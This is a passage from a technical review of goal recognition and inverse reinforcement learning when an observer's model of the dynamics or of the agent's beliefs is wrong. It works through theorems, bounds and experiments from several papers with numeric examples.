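The 2020 thesis *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* measures this effect with learned models. The author trained neural networks to predict the motion of particles and vehicles, then used the networks to infer which of about four or five destinations an agent was heading for. The networks' mean squared errors were between 0.000007 and 0.00017.

For each destination, the program plans an ideal route from the start. It also plans a route that passes through the observed states and then continues to the destination. If ε is the total squared distance between the two routes, the likelihood of the observations is 1/(1 + ε), so it is 1 when the routes coincide and 0.67 when ε is 0.5. The program did much better with the true dynamics, unless it could see a large part of the route:

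| Task | Share of states observed | Correct with true dynamics | Correct with learned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear motion, 100 steps | 5% | 93% | 67% |
| Linear motion, 100 steps | 10% | 96% | 72% |
| Slippery ground, 20 steps | 5% | 85% | 70% |
| Slippery ground, 20 steps | 10% | 90% | 65% |
| Slippery ground, 20 steps | 30% or 50% | 100% | 100% |

In the linear tasks, the program also had to guess the goal after each new observation, before seeing the rest. The accuracy of these guesses was about 78% with the true dynamics and between 46% and 49% with the learned models.

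The thesis suggests that errors accumulate along the longer routes and proposes a training loss that accounts for this. The starting points and destinations in the test problems also differed from those in the training data. *Online Probabilistic Goal Recognition over Nominal Models* (2019), an earlier paper on the linear tasks, attributes the lower accuracy to networks that sometimes generalised poorly. More observations probably help because the program then needs the model only to fill short gaps.

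Some of the drop may come from the planner instead. The thesis used gradient-based planners, which can get stuck on poor routes. A second scoring method, based on the costs of routes, did little better than chance on the linear tasks even with the true dynamics. That method did much better in a small test that gave the planner ten times as many optimisation steps.

### Inferring the target of a reach

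People make similar inferences when they watch someone move. In *Modeling human intention inference in continuous 3D domains*, Qian, Kryven and colleagues (2021) showed participants videos of an actor reaching for one of up to 18 objects on a table. Each video stopped partway through, and the participants guessed the target.

The team compared the guesses with those of four models. Three leave out the mechanics of the body. One of these favours objects near the wrist, and the other two extend the wrist's path, one in a straight line and the other along a parabola. The fourth model, BodyGen, is based on inverse planning. It simulates a jointed body with the actor's proportions, uses MPPI to plan low-effort reaches to every object, and favours the objects whose simulated reaches look most like the real one.

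The first experiment had 80 participants and the other two had 30 each. In the second, where chance accuracy was about 6%, participants beat chance after seeing 45% of the video if the actor was standing or if a transparent barrier stood on the table. If the actor began seated, they needed to see 65%.

BodyGen had its clearest advantage early in reaches over the barrier. In the third experiment, which had fewer objects, it predicted most participants' guesses better than the parabola did when the video stopped at 35% or 45%. For one target, BodyGen identified the right object as soon as the figure began to lift its arm, as people did, while the parabola identified it only after the hand had passed over the barrier. Lifting the arm so high would waste effort if nothing were in the way, so using a model without the barrier leads to the wrong inference about the goal, much as using a model with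 an open door does for the detour. Late in a reach, extending the wrist's path worked about as well as BodyGen, because the hand was already near the target.

The differences between the models were mostly small, and the study measured how well each model matched human guesses, which could themselves be wrong. BodyGen is also only a rough model of a body. Its joints are hand-tuned, and it slides on a platform instead of walking. It helped anyway, which suggests that a transition model can be inaccurate in many ways and still support good inferences, as long as it includes the constraint that explains the movement.

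### Rewards that fit equally well

When the list of possible goals is short, a small model error usually changes their probabilities only slightly. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a whole reward function instead of comparing a few listed goals, which makes much larger mistakes possible.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, analyse the three standard assumptions about how an agent behaves: it always takes the best action, it chooses with the exponential rule above, or it maximises reward while keeping its actions as random as possible. They prove that if the observer's transition function differs at all from the true one, there is no guarantee that the inferred reward is within a distance of 0.5 of the true reward, where the largest possible distance is 1.

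Their distance compares how two rewards rank policies. It ignores changes that leave the ranking the same, such as doubling every reward. Two rewards are at distance 0 if they rank all policies in the same order, and at distance 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. A constant reward, which makes all policies equally good, is exactly 0.5 from any reward that prefers some policies to others. An observer with a slightly wrong model therefore has no better guarantee than one who ignored the agent's behaviour and guessed that it wanted nothing. (Skalse and Abate also describe 0.5 as the distance between nearly unrelated rewards, but by their formula that distance is about 0.7.)

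The proof relies on a change to the reward called S′-redistribution, where S′ stands for the next state. Suppose an action leads to state X or state Y with equal probability. Adding 1,000 to the reward for reaching X and subtracting 1,000 from the reward for reaching Y leaves the action's expected reward unchanged. An agent would behave the same way with either reward function, so we could not learn which one it has by observing it, however long we watched.

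Now suppose the observer believes the probabilities are equal, but X really has a probability of 51%. In the real system, the change adds 0.51 × 1,000 − 0.49 × 1,000 = 20 to the expected reward each time the agent takes the action. With the signs reversed, it subtracts 20. If these amounts are large enough, one reward function mainly favours taking the action as often as possible and the other mainly favours avoiding it. The two rank policies in nearly opposite orders, so their distance is close to 1, and any single answer must be at least about 0.5 from one of them. A more accurate model doesn't restore the guarantee, because a larger added reward can offset the smaller error in the probabilities.

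The reward is even less constrained for outcomes that are impossible under the model. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) points out that S′-redistribution can change the reward for such outcomes by any amount. An observer who thinks the door is open believes that nobody can push it and stay where they are. The inferred reward could therefore include a million points for pushing the door and staying in place, and still fit the observed behaviour equally well. A robot that maximised this reward in the real building would push against the closed door forever.

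In another example, an agent moves on a grid whose opposite edges connect. On slippery ground, each attempted move goes straight or along either neighbouring diagonal, with equal probability. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for any movement with a rightward component and −1 for any with a leftward component. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each rightward diagonal, with the signs reversed for leftward moves. On slippery ground, the average reward for attempting to go right is 1 under both functions, since (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1 for the second, and the average for attempting to go up or down is 0. The agent therefore behaves the same way under either function. If every move went as intended, it would go right under the first function and left under the second.

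Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for errors in the discount factor. Errors in β do much less harm. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that assuming the wrong β only rescales the inferred reward, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

The theorem describes the worst case, so it doesn't predict how large the error will usually be. A single pair of badly matched reward functions is enough to rule out a guarantee, even if the inference would work well for most rewards that real agents have.

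### A bound on the learner's behaviour

Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, prove a more reassuring result for the case where an expert acts in one system and a learner must act in another with different transitions. The learner looks for a policy that matches the share of time the expert spent in each state, with earlier steps counting more, and is otherwise as random as possible. This search also produces a reward function that explains the policy.

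The comparison is with an ideal learner that watched an expert in its own system. The difference between their true returns is at most

γR_max/(1 − γ)² × d

where R_max is the largest absolute reward. The mismatch d is twice the total variation distance between the two systems' next-state probabilities, for the state and action where this distance is largest.

The inferred reward does not appear in the bound. The true reward depends only on the state, so a learner that spends the same share of its time in each state as the expert did earns the same return. The loss is then the difference between the best returns available in the two systems, which the simulation lemma bounds.

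With R_max = 1, γ = 0.9 and 1% of the probability misplaced, the loss is at most 1.8, where returns range from −10 to 10. At γ = 0.99, returns range from −100 to 100 and the bound is 198, so it guarantees almost nothing. If a door is open in one system and closed in the other, d = 2 and the bound is useless even at γ = 0.9. The theorem also assumes that the learner can match the expert's use of time, which may be impossible if the expert walked through a door that is closed for the learner.

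Viano and colleagues show how the loss arises in a system with three states. From the start, one action leads to a good state, which gives a reward of 1 at every later step, and the other leads to a bad state, which gives −1. The expert always tries for the good state but ends up in the bad one 10% of the time, while the learner's actions always work. To match the expert, the learner chooses the bad state 10% of the time. With γ = 0.9, its expected return is 7.2, instead of the 9 it would get by always choosing the good state.

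The learner has mistaken bad luck for a weaker preference, but the reward it infers is still higher for the good state. If it had maximised that reward, it would have chosen the good state every time and lost nothing. The loss of 1.8 is only a tenth of the general bound of 18, although Viano and colleagues call the bound tight. The example shows that the loss can grow in proportion to the mismatch, but not that it can grow as fast with the horizon as the bound allows.

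The proposed remedy trains the learner against an imaginary opponent that sometimes takes over and makes the worst possible move. In the three-state example, an opponent that acts 10% of the time accounts for all the expert's accidents, so the learner itself always chooses the good state. In grid worlds where the expert's moves were up to 20% random, this method stayed close to the best possible performance while the standard method deteriorated. It did slightly worse when the expert's moves were hardly random. The engineer also needs a rough idea of the mismatch to choose how often the opponent acts.

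### Why both theorems hold

In their theorems, Skalse and Abate consider whether the inferred reward ranks all policies correctly, whatever the true reward might be, while Viano and colleagues consider how well one policy performs in the learner's own system. A reward function can explain that policy perfectly and still be a very poor guide to actions the policy never takes, or to a system with different transitions.

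They also allow different rewards. S′-redistribution changes the rewards for different outcomes of the same action. This isn't possible when the reward depends only on the current state, as in the analysis by Viano and colleagues, because every outcome of an action then has the same reward. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible rewards could avoid some of their negative results, but warn that the true reward must still be among those allowed. Even with such a restriction, a wrong transition model can lead to the wrong goal. In the closed-door example, the possible goals are just rooms, and the observer still infers the wrong one.

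*Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes a bound that helps to connect the results. It assumes that the reward depends on the state and action. For every reward function that explains the behaviour under the true transitions, another one explains the estimated behaviour under the estimated transitions and differs from it, for any state and action, by at most

γ Σ |V(s′) × (P(s′) − P̂(s′))|

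Here P and P̂ are the true and estimated probabilities of each next state, and V is the value of that state. An extra term applies if the observer wrongly thinks the agent sometimes takes an action it never takes. If values lie between −100 and 100 and the model misplaces 1% of the probability, the difference is at most 2. So when the model is nearly correct, there is always a nearly correct reward function that explains the behaviour. But many other reward functions explain it equally well, and the observations don't show which one to choose.

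Watching the agent in several systems can narrow the set of rewards that explain its behaviour. For example, adding 1,000 to the reward for X and subtracting 1,000 from the reward for Y has no effect on behaviour when X and Y are equally likely, but may change it when X has a probability of 60%. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, describes a 2022 proof that the inferred reward will transfer to new systems if the observed systems' transitions differ enough, even when the observer cannot identify the reward completely. However, the comparison may mislead if the observer does not know the transitions in each system.

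### When reward errors stay in proportion

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) ask when a better model of a person's behaviour leads to a better estimate of the reward. In their analysis, the reward depends on parameters θ, and the observer chooses the θ that makes the recorded actions most likely.

Hong and colleagues show that when actions are continuous, they can construct, for any dataset and any model of behaviour, a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose parameters the observer gets badly wrong. The squared error in the inferred parameters is more than half the largest possible value. They consider this unlikely to occur in practice, because the construction changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the dataset.

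Their positive result assumes that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against the parameters, curves downward by at least a fixed amount c. Roughly, this means that if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. The expected squared error in the parameters is then at most 2/c times the average KL divergence between the person's real action probabilities and the model's. If the only fault is a difference Δ between the transitions the person plans with and those the observer assumes, measured in the same way as d, this divergence is at most

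2|A|R_max/(1 − γ)² × Δ

where |A| is the number of actions. It makes no difference to the bound whether the person or the observer is wrong about the transitions.

The bound on the squared error is proportional to Δ, so the observer has to cut Δ to a quarter to halve the limit on the error itself. The bound is also very loose. With five actions, R_max = 1, γ = 0.9 and 1% of the probability misplaced, it allows a KL divergence of 20, at which the recorded actions could be hundreds of millions of times less likely under the model than under the person's real behaviour.

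The errors were much less severe in experiments. Hong and colleagues simulated people in three grid worlds who underestimated how often their moves would go astray, and people playing the game LunarLander who misjudged their engines' power. In both settings, small errors in the transitions led to small errors in the inferred reward. The researchers also recorded ten real people playing LunarLander, who tended not to allow for gravity and often crashed before reaching the landing pad. They trained a policy to imitate these players, then gave the observer a series of models increasingly close to that policy. The inferred reward became steadily more accurate as the models improved.

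These tests were easier than inferring an unrestricted reward because the observer had to find only one number, which was the value of the goal in the grid worlds and the position of the pad in LunarLander. Hong and colleagues also assume that a single set of parameters fits the behaviour best. Skalse and Abate object that this is false in most real problems, and that nobody has shown how often the curvature assumption holds. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task in which it fails.

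## Inferring an agent's goals together with its beliefs about the dynamics

An observer needs to know how the world works and also how the agent believes it works. An accurate model of the world can't replace a model of the agent's beliefs. Suppose that an agent walks three steps straight towards a closed door. Room A is behind the door and a cupboard stands beside it. The observer considers the two destinations equally likely and knows that the door is closed. If the agent knew this too, each step might have a probability of 0.2 under goal A and 0.8 if the goal is the cupboard. The probability of A would be

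0.2³/(0.2³ + 0.8³) = 0.008/0.520 ≈ 0.015

But if the agent believes that the door is open, each step has a probability of 0.8 under both goals, and the probability of A stays at 0.5. An observer who assumes that the agent knows about the door will be almost certain, without justification, that the goal is the cupboard.

Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, state the problem with three unknowns: the agent's reward, the transitions it believes in, and the real transitions. Each recorded step contributes

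log π(a | s) + log P(s′ | s, a)

to the log-likelihood. The policy π depends on the reward and the believed transitions, while P is the real transition model. The recorded outcomes are therefore evidence about the real world, but the actions are evidence only about the reward and the beliefs combined.

In their experiments, Herman and colleagues assumed that the agent's beliefs were correct. Under this assumption, the agent's actions also provide evidence about the real transitions, even ones that nobody recorded. They tested the method on a grid based on a satellite image, where moves succeeded 80% of the time on open ground and 30% in forest. If an agent keeps walking around a forest, the observer can infer that the forest is hard to cross. Estimating the reward and the transitions together gave more accurate models than estimating the transitions first, especially with few demonstrations,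 and the advantage carried over to a second map. But the simulated agents all had correct beliefs, so the experiments did not test how well the method works when an agent's beliefs are mistaken.

### Odd goals or wrong beliefs

Someone who presses the left button may want to go left, or may want to go right and believe that the buttons are swapped. If the observer puts no limits on what the agent might believe, almost any goal can explain any fixed behaviour. For any reward that makes some states better than others, the agent's behaviour is optimal if it believes that the action it takes always leads to the best state and every other action leads to the worst.

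Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a broader result about "planners", their term for rules that turn a reward into behaviour. A planner can include false beliefs and every other source of error. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. The agent walking towards the closed door may want room A and be mistaken, or it may want to stand at the door. It may also want nothing and follow a fixed routine, or hate standing there and always choose the worst action. Watching it in more environments doesn't necessarily help, because the false explanations can fit its behaviour there too.

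Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't identify the agent's goal either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward. No explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour, because running the planner on the reward reproduces that behaviour. An explanation in which the agent follows a fixed routine, whatever its reward, is close to this minimum, while a realistic account of someone's desires and biases is probably longer. Reversing both the reward and the planner also adds almost nothing to the length, so an explanation with the opposite goal is about as simple as the true one. Part of this argument is informal, since the length of a program depends on the programming language.

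According to *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a program that fits an expert's reward and believed dynamics by maximising the likelihood alone raises the reward for the expert's actions and also changes the believed dynamics so that those actions lead to better states. Either change makes the actions look sensible, so the program can't distinguish a high reward from false optimism without a prior that restrains the estimates.

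Different combinations of goals and beliefs about the dynamics can explain the same behaviour. To choose between them, researchers have mainly added information that the behaviour doesn't contain, either by using tasks with known goals or by restricting what the agent might believe.

### Learning beliefs from known goals

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, first watch a person pursue known goals and estimate the person's internal dynamics, the transitions the person believes in. They then use this estimate to infer unknown goals. Ordinary regression can't do the first step, because it needs the next state that the person expected, and the recordings contain only the one that occurred. The program instead searches for dynamics that would make the recorded actions sensible. It uses the exponential choice rule described earlier with β = 1, where

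Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)], with s′ from the internal dynamics

and V(s) is the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q) over all actions. The program fits one set of internal dynamics for all tasks and a separate Q for each, with a penalty wherever the equation fails.

With a single task, the program can fit all of a person's actions by inferring that the person believes every action leads straight to the target. Using several tasks prevents this, because the same beliefs must explain movements towards different targets. Reddy and colleagues also tried restricting the next states a person could expect to those that some real action could produce. The program could then infer that a person had confused two buttons, but not that they expected to jump across the map.

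One of their simulated users had to move a dot to a target with arrow keys. Each press changed the dot's velocity by 0.01 per step, but the user believed that it moved the dot by 0.01 and no further. Suppose the target is 0.25 to the right. The user presses right for eight steps, and by then the dot is 0.03 past the target and moving at 0.08 per step. The user then presses left, but the dot overshoots by 0.39 before it turns back. An observer who assumed that the user understood inertia would probably infer a target farther away. The program correctly inferred that the user believed the keys set the velocity.

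Standard inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) failed to recover useful rewards on a grid where simulated users confused which button did what. It recovered accurate rewards when it used the estimated internal dynamics, meaning the users' estimated beliefs about what each button did. A variant of Herman and colleagues' method, which had to estimate the rewards and the internal dynamics together, did better than chance but much worse than the method with known goals.

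Twelve people then played LunarLander, with nine possible landing sites. Each played 45 episodes with assistance and 45 without, and the order varied between participants. The program represented their beliefs as a mixture of 100 versions of the game's physics. The version that best explained their unassisted play ran more slowly than the real game, so its forces were weaker. When a player pressed a key, the assistant calculated where the lander would go next under the slower physics. Without knowing the landing site, it then took the action that would produce the most similar result in the real game.

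Assistance significantly increased successful landings and reduced crashes (p < 0.0001 for both). Players' average agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a scale from 1 to 7. They also switched between actions 84 times a minute, up from 18.

The study shows that the estimated dynamics are useful, but not that the players believed they were accurate. The assistance also lowered the lander's average speed by 30%, which would help anyone who reacts too slowly, whatever they believe about gravity. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people may know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler version because it takes less effort.

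### Beliefs measured from brain activity

Golub, Yu and Chase (2015), in *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control*, tested the same idea in an experiment where they knew both the goal and the real dynamics. Two monkeys moved a cursor to targets on a screen using the recorded activity of tens of neurons. The experimenters set the rule that moved the cursor:

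xₜ = Axₜ₋₁ + Buₜ + b

Here x is the cursor's position and velocity, u is the neural activity, and A, B and b are fixed numbers. Visual information took 100 milliseconds to affect one monkey's neural activity and 133 to affect the other's. Even so, the monkeys' commands pointed more accurately at the target from the cursor's current position than from the last position they could have seen. This suggests that the monkeys were predicting the cursor's movement.

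The researchers then estimated each monkey's own version of A, B and b, assuming that the monkey always aimed straight at the target from where it predicted the cursor to be. The difference between the monkeys' versions and the real rule explained about 65% of their movement errors, which an observer might easily have treated as random noise. The monkeys were skilled, with success rates of nearly 100%, so practice had not removed the mismatch.

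The estimate depends on the assumption about aiming. If a monkey had deliberately taken a curved path, the method would have attributed the curve to a false belief.

### Restricting what the agent can believe

Neuroscientists often can't see everything an animal bases its actions on. Kwon, Daptardar and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, study a task in which an agent steers through a virtual world to catch a firefly. The firefly is visible only briefly, and the agent has to estimate its own position from noisy visual motion. The experimenter knows where the agent is and what it does, but not what it sees or where it thinks the firefly is.

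Inverse rational control assumes that the agent acts optimally according to its own model of the task, which may be wrong. The experimenter describes this model with a few parameters θ for the rewards, the dynamics and the noise in the agent's senses. A neural network that takes θ as an input first learns good policies for the whole range of θ, so the method doesn't have to train a new agent for every guess. To evaluate a guess, the method samples 50 possible sequences of observations, works out what an agent with those parameters would have believed given each sequence, and calculates how likely the recorded actions were. It then adjusts θ to make those actions more likely.

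Suppose an agent believes each push moves it 1.25 metres, when it really moves 1 metre. If the agent is heading for a firefly 10 metres away and can't see its progress, it will stop after eight pushes, 2 metres short. An observer who assumed the agent's beliefs were correct might conclude that it was saving effort. Fireflies at several distances can help distinguish these explanations, because the false belief makes the agent stop at 80% of every distance, while a dislike of effort could make it ignore distant fireflies.

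In an earlier paper of the same title, Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow (2019) state that inferring rewards and dynamics together is ill-posed in general but possible with a sufficiently constrained model. Kwon and colleagues accurately recovered the parameters of simulated agents from 500 attempts to catch a firefly, each with about 5 to 15 recorded steps. However, these agents came from the same family of models that the program searched. With a real animal, the best fit within that family could still be wrong.

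### Rewards from a world model with limited data

An observer who has only a fixed dataset may also have to learn the real dynamics from it. In *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2024) train a transition model on recorded transitions and then infer the expert's reward using a two-level optimization. The lower level finds the best policy in the learned model for a candidate reward, with a penalty where the model is uncertain, as in MOPO, and a bonus for some randomness in the actions. The upper level adjusts the reward to make the expert's recorded actions more likely under that policy.

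Solving the lower level completely for every candidate reward would take too long, so the program alternates between the levels. It improves the policy a little, then raises the reward for what the expert did and lowers it for what the policy does in the learned model.

To make the calculation manageable, the program maximises an approximation of the likelihood. The error of this approximation is at most

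γC/(1 − γ) × (average model error where the expert goes)

where C is a constant and the model error is twice the total variation distance. The data therefore need to cover only the states and actions that the expert visits. Halving the error takes about four times as many transitions.

This guarantee is limited because even the exact likelihood uses a policy computed in the learned model. The program finds a reward that fits nearly as well as possible under that model, which may not be the expert's reward. In the earlier example of an agent that takes a detour around a closed door, accurate data on the detour would satisfy the coverage condition. But if the learned model has the door open, the best-fitting reward may still place the goal in the wrong room. The penalty can help if the model's prediction about the door is uncertain. It makes the route through the door less attractive, so the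 detour again makes sense for an agent going to the room behind it. The penalty has no effect if the prediction is wrong but made with high confidence.

Zeng and colleagues tested the method on three simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with 5,000 expert demonstrations. They varied the data for the transition model. The medium-replay data contain the experience that a policy collected while it was still learning. The table gives the learned policy's return as a share of the expert's:

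| Data for the transition model | Half-cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 63% | 70% | 74% |
| Medium-replay | 76% | 87% | 74% |
| Medium-expert | 92% | 95% | 78% |
| Best competing method | 37% | 88–95% | 59% |

The method beat its competitors on the half-cheetah and the walker with every dataset, but never came first on the hopper. It did best with the medium-expert data, which cover the expert's behaviour most fully, as the theory would suggest. These returns measure the policy's performance, so they are only indirect evidence about the reward. A more direct test used a reward inferred with one dataset to label the transitions in another. A policy trained on those labels did about as well as one trained with a reward inferred with the second dataset.

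### Adapting to how an agent moves

Some recent methods jointly estimate an agent's goal and how it moves. *Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics* (Yin, Lu and Mou, 2025) assumes that the probability of a step is proportional to exp(−α × detour), where the detour is the extra distance the step adds to the shortest route to the goal. The unknown α plays the same role as β in the exponential choice rule. The method updates its estimates of α and the goal after every step, and allows the goal to change.

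If the assumed α is too high, a single step can change the inferred goal too much. A step that adds one unit of distance is about 7 times less likely than a direct one when α is 2, but about 3,000 times less likely when α is 8. In a test where the true value was 2 and a simpler version of the program assumed 8, the inferred goal fluctuated between consecutive steps. The inferred goal was steadier when the program estimated α instead.

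On 500 simulated paths with 45 possible goals, the program gave the true goal an average probability of 0.34. A version with a fixed α gave it 0.31, and one that also assumed the goal never changed gave it 0.17, so most of the improvement came from allowing the goal to change. The only part of the title's "unknown kinematics" that the program had to infer was α, because it already knew the map and the shortest routes.

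Anschel and Keren (2026), in *WoRD*, replace handwritten dynamics with a diffusion model trained on recorded paths to known goals. For each candidate goal, the model generates likely paths and steers them towards the observed positions. Bayes' rule then gives more probability to goals whose paths fit the observations well. The researchers tested this on vehicles at roundabouts and pedestrians at intersections, at locations that were not in the training data. They counted how often the most probable goal was correct, and how often a method gave a wrong goal a probability of at least 92%:

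| Method | Vehicles, correct | Pedestrians, correct | Vehicles, confidently wrong | Pedestrians, confidently wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalman filters, handwritten dynamics | 53% | 31% | 30% | 48% |
| Particle filter, handwritten dynamics | 63% | 54% | 25% | 29% |
| Neural network classifier | 63% | 57% | 48% | 51% |
| Same diffusion model without steering | 65% | 59% | 22% | 24% |
| WoRD | 71% | 66% | 14% | 17% |

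The classifier was confidently wrong about half the time, so learning from data was not enough by itself. Vehicles going to different exits follow the same arc for most of a roundabout, so a good observer should remain uncertain until a vehicle begins to turn off. Kalman filters were right 81% of the time in the simplest simulation but were far less accurate on real pedestrians. But WoRD's accuracy fell by 19 percentage points between the same two tests and the particle filter's by 21, so learned motion did not clearly transfer better than handwritten dynamics.

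The recorded paths that WoRD learns from already reflect both an agent's beliefs and the real dynamics, so the method doesn't need to separate them. If pedestrians often walk up to a closed gate before turning back, the model can learn that this is a normal way to reach a goal beyond it. However, the method assumes that the obstacles stay the same. If someone closes another gate, the learned paths don't show how pedestrians who haven't noticed the change will behave.
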